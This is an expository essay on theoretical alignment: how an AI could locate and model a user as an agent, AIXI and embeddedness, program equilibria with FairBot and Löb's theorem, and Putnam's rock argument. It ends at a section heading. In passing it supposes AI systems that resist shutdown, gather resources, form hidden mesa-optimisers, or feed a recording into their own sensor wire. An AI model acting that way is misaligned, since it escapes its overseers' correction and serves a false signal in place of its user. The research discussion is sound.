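# Identifying agents for AI alignment, and modelling agents as computations

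## Why some alignment proposals have to find agents

AI alignment studies how to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. In most methods used today, developers collect people's ratings or comparisons of the system's answers and train the system to give answers that people rate highly. A smaller, more theoretical group of proposals instead defines the goal as a mathematical objective that refers to somebody in the world, usually "the user", and leaves the system to work out who that is and what they want. The system must then find that person in its own model of the world, which may consist of particles or fields with nothing labelled "person". The objective therefore needs a formal test to distinguish things that pursue goals from things that do not.

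In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, whose research programme aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, describes a scene in which an AI starts up in a room with one person. The person can read everything the AI prints on a terminal, and the AI can watch the person through a camera. Suppose the person is a woman who wants a train ticket and types her request at the terminal.

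She is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions based on what it observes to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The word covers people, animals and machines, not only software sold as "agents". Her policy is the function that takes everything she has observed and done so far and returns her next action. For example, it might return asking for a slower train when the fare is above £60. A program is a finite text that a computer can execute. Different programs can compute the same policy, as when one compares the fare with 60 and another looks it up in a long table. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, such as 1 for arriving by noon and 0 for arriving later.

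Each of the AI's hypotheses is a complete candidate description of the world, to which the AI gives some credence. In one hypothesis, a woman sits in front of the camera; in another, the camera's cable carries an old recording of her. The description complexity of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A line of a million zeros has a very short program, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. A simplicity prior is a set of starting credences that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. In the standard example, the Solomonoff prior, each extra bit of program halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts with about a thousandth of its credence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that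 description complexities, and therefore the prior, depend on the choice of universal computer, called the "reference machine". Switching reference machines changes description complexities by at most a constant, though the constant can be large.

### AIXI and the Cartesian boundary

The textbook model of an agent separates it from its environment. The two interact only through the actions the agent takes and the observations it receives. Theorists call the line between them a Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, and they assume it before the analysis begins.

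AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the idealised form of this picture. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, starts from a simplicity prior as a formal version of Occam's razor, and picks the plan with the highest expected utility. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the definitions. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. AIXI's credence that a series of percepts will follow a series of actions is, up to a constant factor,

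$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U$ is the universal computer and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The sum runs over every program that would output exactly those percepts when given those actions. AIXI then follows the policy that maximises expected total reward under $\xi$. No computer can run this calculation, and its use is as a standard against which to compare other designs.

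Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is simulating him. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) calls models of this type "dualistic" and models in which the agent is part of the world "embedded".

The dualistic picture gives no way to pick out the woman at the terminal. Each program $p$ in the sum generates the AI's percepts, and she appears in it, if at all, as part of whatever produces the camera's pixels. Nothing in the program separates her from the rest. AIXI doesn't need that separation, because its reward arrives as a number in the percept. Kosoy also objects to how AIXI measures simplicity, under the name "Cartesian privilege". Physicists call a theory simple when the equations for its particles or fields are short. AIXI instead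 measures the length of a program that predicts its own inputs, which is like judging a physical theory by the length of the equations for the colour values on someone's retina.

AIXI also has trouble with environments that contain other agents. Its hypotheses cover every environment that a computer can approximate from below, but a computer cannot approximate AIXI itself in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that if the environment contained a second AIXI, the true environment would therefore lie outside the first one's hypotheses. Weaker agents face a simpler form of the same problem. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation finishes.

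Several theorists have tried to remove the boundary between agent and environment. The most direct attempt, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, applies the universal prior to actions and percepts together, so the agent's hypotheses have to explain its own actions too. They analysed it in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on that rule. No computer could produce those sequences, and whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions is an open question. Wyeth and Hutter also show that rescaling the prior into a proper probability distribution restores learning in any deterministic environment.

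A more developed variant, reflective AIXI, gives the agent and its environment access to an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the outputs of machines like themselves. The agent's hypotheses can then include agents of its own kind. Kosoy objects that many such oracles exist and that all the agents have to use the same one, as if their design had been centrally coordinated. Orseau and Ring went furthest in removing the boundary between agent and environment, with a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's memory tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The boundary is therefore hard to give up, even though it picks out only the AI and no other agents. A theory without it needs an account of where any agent is, including the AI.

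### From an objective to a test for agents

The need for a test follows from the form of the objective. The AI gives each hypothesis $h$ a credence $P(h)$. For each policy $\pi$ it might follow, it works out how good the results would be if $h$ were true, and takes the average:

$$\text{value}(\pi) = \sum_h P(h)\; \mathbb{E}_{h,\pi}[u]$$

With a reward channel, $u$ is a function of the AI's percepts. Every hypothesis predicts percepts, so the same $u$ applies to all of them. If the objective is instead what the user wants, $u$ becomes $u_{\text{user}(h)}$, the utility function of whoever the user is if hypothesis $h$ is true. The user differs between hypotheses. It may be a woman under one and her brother under another, while under a third there is only a recording. The developers cannot specify the user for each hypothesis in advance, because they do not know which hypotheses the AI will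 consider or what physics those will contain. They need a function that takes any hypothesis and returns either somebody or nobody, and the objective needs a rule for the case where it returns nobody.

Such a function must first find the agents and then choose which to serve. Kosoy lists agents that the AI should not serve by mistake, including its own descendants, other AIs, aliens, animals and people who lived in the past. Her protocol, which she now calls computational superimitation, makes the choice using the short causal loop between screen and camera, which connects the AI to the woman and to no one else.

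Defining the user as whatever is in front of the camera does not avoid the need to identify an agent. That definition picks out a body, a chair and some air, without specifying a utility function for any of them. To learn what the woman in front of the camera wants, the AI needs her policy, or the program that produces it, and some reason to interpret that policy as goal-directed. A procedure that supplied both would effectively be a test for agency.

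AIXI describes what the best agent would do, given a utility function and a universal computer. The missing theory, which Kosoy calls "descriptive agent theory", would identify which existing systems are agents, and of what kind, without assuming their utility functions in advance. An earlier measure by Legg and Hutter partly does this. It gives every policy a score, essentially its expected utility under the Solomonoff prior, and AIXI scores highest. However, the score depends on the choice of universal computer, and no useful theorem bounds how much it can vary. The measure also assumes that reward is one of the agent's observation channels, but a human user has no such channel for anyone to read.

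Letting the utility function vary creates the opposite problem, because every policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that rewards following exactly that policy. A stone, for example, is optimal for a utility function that rewards lying still. Armstrong and Mindermann used similar reasoning to argue that it is essentially impossible to infer a utility function from behaviour alone. Kosoy thinks it is possible if the theory penalises contrived utility functions for their complexity, and much of the later work depends on whether she is right.

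### Three questions about the person at the terminal

Even if the AI knows the woman is the user, it still has to work out her policy, and Kosoy raises three questions about how it could do that.

The camera records what the woman did, but this determines only a small part of her policy, which also covers what she would do in situations that never arose. If there are thirty such situations, each with a possible answer of yes or no, more than a billion policies agree with the record. The situations that matter most for a powerful AI are among the unobserved ones, since nobody has yet seen her respond to the options that such an AI could offer. Treating agents as programs is attractive mainly because a program determines its output even on inputs it has never received. An AI that could find the program the woman is running, in whatever sense a brain runs one, would therefore have her whole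 policy from a limited stretch of her life.

An AI that infers a user's goals from her behavior needs a boundary between her and her environment. If the boundary includes her eyes and muscles, her inputs are the light on her retinas and her outputs are her muscle contractions. It could also be the surface of her brain, where the inputs and outputs are the electrical potentials of neurons, or the surface of her cortex. Each choice gives a different policy and can give different goals. Suppose she means to type "noon" and her finger slips. If her outputs are muscle contractions, the slip is part of her policy, and the AI has to explain why she asked for something else. If the boundary is the cortex, the slip is an accident that happens after she has acted. Inner speech is harder to classify. If she thinks "too expensive" and types nothing, an AI that counts inner speech as output learns something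 about her, while one that doesn't only observes her sitting still. Kosoy speculates that a mature version of her theory would class some of a person's inner life as input and output.

The last question is how to make the AI refer to the right thing. Suppose the developers have settled on the muscles, and they tape sensors to the woman's forearms and connect these to the AI. The AI might learn to refer to the muscles or to the sensors, and the data fit both readings until somebody plays a recording into the wire, or the AI discovers that it can do so itself. An AI that had learned to refer to the sensors would then treat the recording as its user's choices. A simplicity prior like AIXI's gives no obvious protection, because the signal in the wire is closer to the AI's percepts than the muscle is and may well be easier to specify in terms of them. A good test for agency would help, since a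 wire does not choose anything, but it would have to exclude the wire even though the signal matches the woman's movements exactly.

### Which proposals depend on finding agents

Value learning without a reward channel is the clearest example of a proposal that has to find agents. The reason to do without the channel is that people care about things they never observe, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria, which is Kosoy's example. AIXI's utility depends on its own observations, so it can at best depend on reports of malaria. To adopt a person's actual concerns, an AI has to locate that person, infer a utility function defined over the world, and apply it to parts of the world that neither of them observes.

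The other line of work that depends on finding agents looks for ones nobody meant to build. Evolution produced goal-seeking animals without intending to, and some alignment researchers worry that training might produce a goal-seeking subsystem (a "mesa-optimiser") inside a larger network. The usual definition of a mesa-optimiser requires it to search internally over options. *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* argues that this is probably too narrow, because some systems may pursue goals without such a search and without representing the goal explicitly. A detector for these subsystems has to work on systems that resemble no known agent, and a miss could be harmful, though the detector does not have to single out one privileged user.

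Training on human feedback does not require the model to find agents. The developers recruit the raters and build the form they click on, which settles where the rater ends. The training process receives the ratings as numbers, and the model does not need to represent who gave them. The drawback is that training favours whatever raises the ratings, and a rater can give a high rating to an answer they have misunderstood. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from recorded behaviour, is an intermediate case. Its developers supply a record with the demonstrator's actions already marked, so the algorithm does not have to find the demonstrator, but it still has to infer what the demonstrator wanted.

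### Whether agency has a formal definition

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a definition of agency. Nobody has a formal definition of "table" or "democracy", and nobody seems to need one. On this view, agency is a loose cluster of traits, such as planning ahead or persisting through obstacles, and researchers should study the traits one by one. Borderline cases give this view some support. *A relational theory of agency (and goals?)* (Baltieri, 2023) sets out a range of systems that includes hurricanes, ChatGPT and the Watt governor, a device of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine. It also asks whether a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in the simple simulated world of the Game of Life, is an agent. Competent speakers disagree about most of these cases, and it is unclear what fact would settle the disagreement.

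Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make the most careful recent case for the sceptical view in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Their main target is a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it is optimising some utility function. Their running example is a mouse in a maze with cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whichever way it turns, random wandering is indistinguishable from optimal pursuit. Whether this mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller describes the states. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and how, in general, one can tell a system directed at a goal from one directed at the same goal with an added condition. They argue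 that looking inside the system does not help, because the same question arises for a classifier trained on a network's internal states. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves call the black hole and similar cases technical problems that could easily be addressed. They also show that modelling two mice who anticipate each other soon becomes intractable, which is a serious obstacle to measurement but does not refute the definition. Kosoy's objective, for comparison, specifies what an AI should approximate without giving an algorithm for computing it. The problem of grain is more serious, and it applies directly to the woman at the terminal. She may want a ticket, or to see her sister, or to see her sister before the weekend, and an AI that settles on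 the wrong goal could serve her badly. This casts doubt on whether the AI can infer her goals, but gives much less reason to think it could mistake the chair for her.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency is relative to a frame of reference that the observer chooses. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the perspective and not of the system.

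The usual reply to the sceptic is that a definition only has to serve its intended purpose. *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* retracts its author's earlier view that work on the concept should start from philosophical intuitions because the arguments about AI risk rest on them anyway. It starts from the applications instead, and finds that they constrain the definition quite a lot. If the purpose is to predict which systems might resist shutdown or gather resources, then systems low in goal-directedness should not tend to do either. The definition should also include agents that are competent but not optimal, such as an average chess player, because nobody builds optimal ones. And it has to exclude some policies, because a definition that fits every policy can't distinguish goal-directed systems from others.

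The reply is right, but some purposes still need a stricter definition. The word "table" works in ordinary talk because people can leave hard cases undecided. The function $\text{user}(h)$ has to return something for every hypothesis, however strange, and a powerful AI acts on the result. A definition that is good enough for spotting risky systems might therefore still be too loose to use in defining an AI's objective.

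Kosoy also responds to the objection that human beings are too incoherent to count as agents. Asking whether an AI is "aligned" or "safe" already assumes that people have values, at least approximately, and can choose an AI based on them. If someone denies this, they can't meaningfully ask the question. She compares the idea of a person with values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use every day even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison shows that a fuzzy concept can be used precisely, but in the sun's case every reasonable way of choosing the particles puts the centre in nearly the same place. We don't yet know whether every reasonable way of drawing a boundary around the woman at the terminal would give her nearly the same goals. Kosoy expects the matter to be settled by building the theory and seeing where it fails.

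## Agents as source code in games between programs

Some problems in decision theory and game theory define the agent as a program, so nobody has to find it in a model of the world. It remains unclear what kind of object a program is when several computers run it, or when two programmers write it differently. The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own copy.

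### Playing against an exact copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Suppose that both players are copies of one deterministic program with the same input, running on computers that cannot communicate. They will act alike, so either both cooperate and get 2 points each, or both defect and get 1 point each. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their physical effects, still recommends defecting, because nothing in one computer affects the other. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good an outcome they are evidence for, recommends cooperating, because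 one copy's cooperation shows that the other cooperates too.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, accepts the evidential answer but not the reasoning behind it. In one of his examples, a gene makes people more likely to chew gum and also gives them deadly throat abscesses, while chewing gum slightly protects against the abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Evidential decision theory seems to advise against chewing gum because it is a sign of the gene, but giving up gum does not remove the gene. The copies' actions, by contrast, are correlated because the same computation produces both.

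Yudkowsky explains this with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer inspects every transistor in both but does not work out the product, which she knows is either 669,186 or 669,168. She might give each answer a probability of one half. But she would not give a probability of one quarter to Mongolia showing 669,186 and Neptune showing 669,168, because she is sure the screens will agree. If the machines were rolling dice instead, she could learn nothing about one result from the other after a complete inspection. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable to his causal diagrams for the output of the abstract computation, with arrows to both screens. The variable represents the observer's uncertainty about the product, and he does not claim that the product exists somewhere and physically affects the screens.

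He then treats an agent's own decision as a variable of this kind. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) states the rule that an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of the computation it implements, everywhere that computation runs, including in simulations. A program that follows this rule against its copy compares 2 points for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

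A predictor may simulate an agent to predict its choice. Suppose Andy is a person whose mind runs on a computer, and he can take either a closed box alone or the closed box plus $1,000. Before he chooses, a predictor copies him, gives the copy the same choice, and puts $1 million in the closed box only if the copy takes that box alone. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, which decision theorists have disagreed about since 1969. Andy's choice can't change what is already in the box, so under causal decision theory he should take both. In Yudkowsky's view, the computation that Andy runs has already determined what the predictor did, and Andy should take the closed box alone.

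Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, reached a similar view by asking what an AI's decision algorithm should be. The algorithm, $S$, takes an input $X$ that contains all the AI's memories and sensory data. If $S$ returns $Y$ on input $X$, every program that calls $S$ with that input receives $Y$. So does every program that calls $S'$ with that input, where $S'$ is a different subroutine that always gives the same output as $S$. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that contains $S$. The algorithm finds all the programs that its output affects and returns the output that makes them run in the way it prefers.

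This approach became known as updateless decision theory, because the algorithm does not discard possibilities when it receives its input. Dai's example starts with $100 and a fair coin. On heads, somebody asks the AI for the $100. On tails, a predictor gives it $10,000 if it would have paid on heads. If the prediction is reliable, an AI that pays ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always has $100. An AI that first learned that the coin had landed heads and then considered only that case would refuse. In a later version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out in symbols, the algorithm chooses a whole policy $f$ before it looks at any input:

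$$f^* = \arg\max_f \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here $E$ is a possible history of the programs the AI cares about, $U(E)$ is the utility of that history, and $M(f,E)$ is its probability if the AI implements $f$.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present a successor to Yudkowsky's theory in *Functional Decision Theory*, describing it as a new theory of rational action. Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend it in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that academic decision theorists do not take it very seriously. Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the dispute is partly about how to judge rationality. If Andy could see the million through a transparent box, the traditional argument for taking both boxes would be that doing so guarantees him $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people disposed to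 take one box end up richer. A causal decision theorist can reject their advice but accept their description of the agent, agreeing that both copies run one computation while still thinking each should defect.

### Programs that read each other's code

In these examples, the program's designer knows in advance that a copy exists. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the program itself can check whether a copy exists. Each player submits a program, and a computer runs all the programs and gives each one access to the others' text. Tennenholtz took the idea from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

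In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the deviating player gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The programs contain no loops, so they always finish.

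Tennenholtz extends this to any number of players. For each player, he takes the highest payoff that the player can secure when all the others try to keep it low. Any payoffs that the players can reach with independent strategies are possible in some program equilibrium, provided everyone gets at least this minimum. Each program plays its part if all the texts match, and if one player's text differs, the others punish that player. The result allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

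The weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that it compares texts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program, which doesn't change how it runs, is enough to make the other defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. A list of acceptable texts would enlarge the clique, but a person would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

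Another approach is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. If both programs try this, neither finishes, as with Alice and Bob. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies programs that run their opponents but avoid this problem. These are relatively robust because they respond identically to any two programs that behave the same. Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead.

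### Why two FairBots cooperate

The program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which logicians can express statements about programs by encoding the programs as numbers. When two FairBots meet, each one's action depends on a proof about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, and it might seem that neither program could prove anything about the other.

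Write $\Box\varphi$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi$". By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, meaning "if there is a proof of $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", then it can prove $\varphi$ itself. So Peano arithmetic can prove this implication only for statements that it can already prove. This is surprising because the implication seems harmless for any statement.

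The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that means "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$". Suppose $\psi$ has a proof. Peano arithmetic can verify that proof, so it can prove both $\psi$ and that $\psi$ has a proof, and together these give a proof of $\varphi$. By the theorem's assumption, $\varphi$ is then true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this whole argument, so it proves "if $\psi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$". That sentence is $\psi$, so $\psi$ does have a proof, and $\varphi$ follows.

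Now let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let $B$ be the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The rest follows from the code:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first does, so $\Box A \to B$. Likewise, $\Box B \to A$. Peano arithmetic can prove both statements by examining the programs.
2. Suppose there is a proof of "$A$ and $B$". Then there is a proof of $A$ and a proof of $B$.
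3. By step 1, both $B$ and $A$ are then true. Peano arithmetic has now proved $\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves $A \land B$.

There is therefore a proof that each program cooperates. Each FairBot finds the proof about its opponent, so both cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reaches this conclusion by assuming that whatever the formal system proves is true. The assumption is unnecessary for two FairBots, because each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.

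Mutual cooperation depends on FairBot searching for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defecting if it finds none. Löb's theorem does not by itself lead to cooperation. If two programs each searched for a proof that the other defects, defected if they found one and cooperated otherwise, the same four steps would show that both defect.

FairBot defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects, and each gets 1 point. DefectBot's code never returns "cooperate", so if Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no proof of its cooperation exists. The same assumption guarantees that FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. An actual computer could not search infinitely many proofs, but it could check all proofs up to some length and then give up. A bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots limited in this way still cooperate if the limit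 is large enough.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against DefectBot before it cooperates. PrudentBot has to search for this second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot will fail to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

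| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

Barasz and colleagues answer the objection that exploiting CooperateBot is unkind with the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could in principle mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. It therefore fits the description of a player that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting friends. "The world does not come with conveniently labeled 'agents'", they write, and with a broad enough description almost anything could count as a CooperateBot. Somebody has to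 decide what the players are before their programs can play. The programs also need perfectly reliable access to each other's code and possibly enormous amounts of computation. Barasz and colleagues do not conclude that intelligent agents in general will cooperate.

### Function, text and process

CliqueBot and FairBot use different criteria for whether two programs are the same. "The agent is an algorithm" can mean that the agent is the function a program computes, the program's text, or a particular run of the program on a particular machine.

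Suppose the calculator in Mongolia multiplies digit by digit. The one on Neptune rounds 678 up to 700, multiplies by 987 to get 690,900, and subtracts 22 × 987, which is 21,714. Both display 669,186. If they agree on every other input too, they compute the same function, although they have different texts and run as different processes. A second calculator of the Mongolian model would have the same text as the first but run as a separate process. Smashing the first Mongolian calculator would end its process without affecting the function or the text.

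If these devices played the prisoner's dilemma, CliqueBot's test would count the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune as different programs. FairBot's behaviour depends only on what it can prove about its opponent's actions. Barasz and colleagues show that it therefore responds identically to any two "behaviourally equivalent" programs, meaning programs that Peano arithmetic can prove always act alike. This condition is slightly stricter than computing the same function, because two programs might always act alike without any proof that they do.

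A program's text can still matter when another program reads it. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot and FairBot are behaviourally equivalent, so they are the same agent when treated as functions of their opponents, but they can get different results in the same game. An opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text will defect against JustBot, even though JustBot cooperates with it.

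In Dai's and Yudkowsky's theories, the agent is the function, at least for the purpose of making a decision. Dai's $S$ and $S'$ can have different texts, and Yudkowsky accepts that a predictor can take shortcuts, as the young Gauss did when he summed the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. Yudkowsky also distinguishes an algorithm, such as multiplication, from a computation, which is an algorithm with its inputs filled in. Two calculators can run the same computation on 678 × 987 but give different answers to division problems. In the copy case, it is enough for the outputs to match on one input.

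In practice, a simulated agent's inputs will rarely match the real agent's exactly. Andy might sit in a green room while the predictor's simulated Andys sit in rooms of other colours. If 999 of 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, the predictor can be confident that the real Andy will too, since wall colour is unlikely to affect his reasons. But their inputs match only if one ignores differences that don't matter to the decision. Yudkowsky handles imperfect prediction by adding an extra arrow to the diagram, and calls his reasoning for it "somewhat ad-hoc".

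Whether an agent is identified with a function, a program text or a process affects whom an AI would serve. Suppose an AI has to act for the woman at the terminal, and a perfect simulation of her is running in a data centre. If the user is a function, the simulation is the same user, but if the user is a process, the simulation is a second person who is not at the terminal. Text is the least natural of the three options, since nobody wrote her brain in a programming language. All three require an account of when a physical system runs a program.

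### What if a fixed program gave a different output?

To choose an output, a program has to compare what would happen if it returned each of the options. But the output of a deterministic program on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, so assuming any other output leads to a contradiction. For example, 678 × 987 is 669,186. If it were also 669,168, then 18 would equal 0, and dividing by 18 would give 1 = 0. Multiplying by any number would show that this number equals 0 too, so all payoffs would be equal. From such a contradiction, a program could derive any prediction about an output that it does not give.

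One consistent way to imagine a different output is to suppose that a stray particle flips a transistor in the calculator in Mongolia. This changes only that process, so the calculator on Neptune still shows the original number. Editing the program's text before anyone copies it would change every exact copy, but not a version that another programmer wrote independently. If the function's output were different, every calculator would show the new number. The counterfactual therefore depends on whether we identify the agent with the process, the program's text or the function. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, changing the process favours defection, while changing the function favours cooperation.

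Yudkowsky's main reply is that a program doesn't know its output while it is still deciding. Before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. In the same way, a program can consider each of its options without detecting a contradiction. He argues that causal decision theorists do worse, because they imagine Andy and his copy acting differently while knowing that both run the same computation. He adds that his agents describe themselves with the same diagram they would use for anyone else, and get better results in problems like Newcomb's.

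He also makes a weaker argument, that an agent can test the predictions by trying the other action once, out of curiosity. A deterministic program that acts differently must have received a different input or be a different program, so the trial does not show what another output would have led to in the original case. Yudkowsky himself says that experience cannot settle what would have followed from decisions that nobody made.

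His reply explains how a program can consider its options, but not how to work out the consequences of each. When another program calls $S$ directly, Dai can replace the returned value and trace what happens next. When it calls a differently written $S'$, only a theorem connects the two, and the theory must specify which theorems still hold when we suppose something mathematically false. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he does not specify. Yudkowsky likewise gives no method for assigning probabilities to the outputs of computations, and suggests asking a human mathematician for now.

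Barasz and colleagues present provability as a framework for counterfactual reasoning. The framework makes FairBot's behaviour precise, but partly because FairBot only looks for a proof about its opponent and never compares its own options. A program that did compare its options might look for proofs of statements such as "if I defect, I get 3 points". In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the program could prove that it will not defect, it could also prove that defecting would earn it 3 points, or a million, or nothing.

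*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) lists counterfactuals of this kind among the promising subjects for future research. Levinstein and Soares later require that implementations of the same function give the same result even in counterfactual cases. This rules out changing one calculator's result and not the other's, but it doesn't determine everything else that would change. Infra-Bayesian physicalism defines counterfactuals within a theory of which programs the universe runs.

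An AI can work out what the woman at the terminal would do if the fare were £70 by changing her input, because her program then determines the answer. The difficulty arises when the AI tries to infer her goal in refusing the £70 ticket, because that depends on what would have happened if the same program, with the same input, had bought it.

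## Putnam's rock and the question of when a physical system runs a program

In the games between programs, the players ran on computers built for the purpose, so it was clear that they were running. But when an AI looks for the woman at the terminal in its own model of the world, a hypothesis may describe only particles, and the AI needs a rule for when some of those particles run a given program. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and the program it runs "implementation".

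Under the simplest rule, a physical system runs a program if we can label its physical states with the program's states so that the labels follow one another in the order the program prescribes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the simple mapping account and traces it to papers that Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. Putnam later argued that under a rule of this kind, every rock runs every program of a certain basic type.

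### Pairing a rock with an automaton

Putnam makes the argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed list of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. Putnam first considers only automata that receive no input. Sprevak's *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (2012) gives a version with four time steps.

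The automaton has two states, A and B, and alternates between them. The physical system is a rock, observed for four minutes from 12:00. It looks unchanged, but its atoms vibrate, and radiation and gravity from its surroundings disturb it all the time. Let $r_1$ stand for all the exact physical conditions that the rock passes through in the first minute, $r_2$ for those of the second minute, and so on. The construction then writes the two histories side by side:

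| Minute | Rock | Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | $r_1$ | A |
| 12:01 | $r_2$ | B |
| 12:02 | $r_3$ | A |
| 12:03 | $r_4$ | B |

We can define a physical state $a$ as being in either $r_1$ or $r_3$, and a state $b$ as being in either $r_2$ or $r_4$. The rock then goes from $a$ to $b$ to $a$ to $b$. If $a$ stands for A and $b$ for B, the rock's states follow the same sequence as the automaton's, so the rock implements the automaton under the simple rule.

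The construction needs one physical assumption, that the rock is never in exactly the same condition twice, because otherwise a single condition might need both labels. Putnam defends the assumption by pointing to the outside influences on the rock, which never repeat exactly. The construction doesn't otherwise depend on the rock or on this automaton. For a three-state automaton that goes A, B, C and back to A, only the last column changes, and for a longer run the slices of time are shorter.

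Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He said it was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in its molecules' movements matched the program's structure, and that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that a brain runs.

Accepted physical states also group conditions that differ in detail, as $a$ does. Sprevak's examples are a rock's total electric charge, which many arrangements of particles share, and the states of a PC, which can consist of different signals in different places. This counts against many people's first reaction, that $a$ is not a real state of the rock, just two unrelated stretches of its history under one name. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings,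 and looks elsewhere for the mistake in Putnam's argument.

### What the rock would have done

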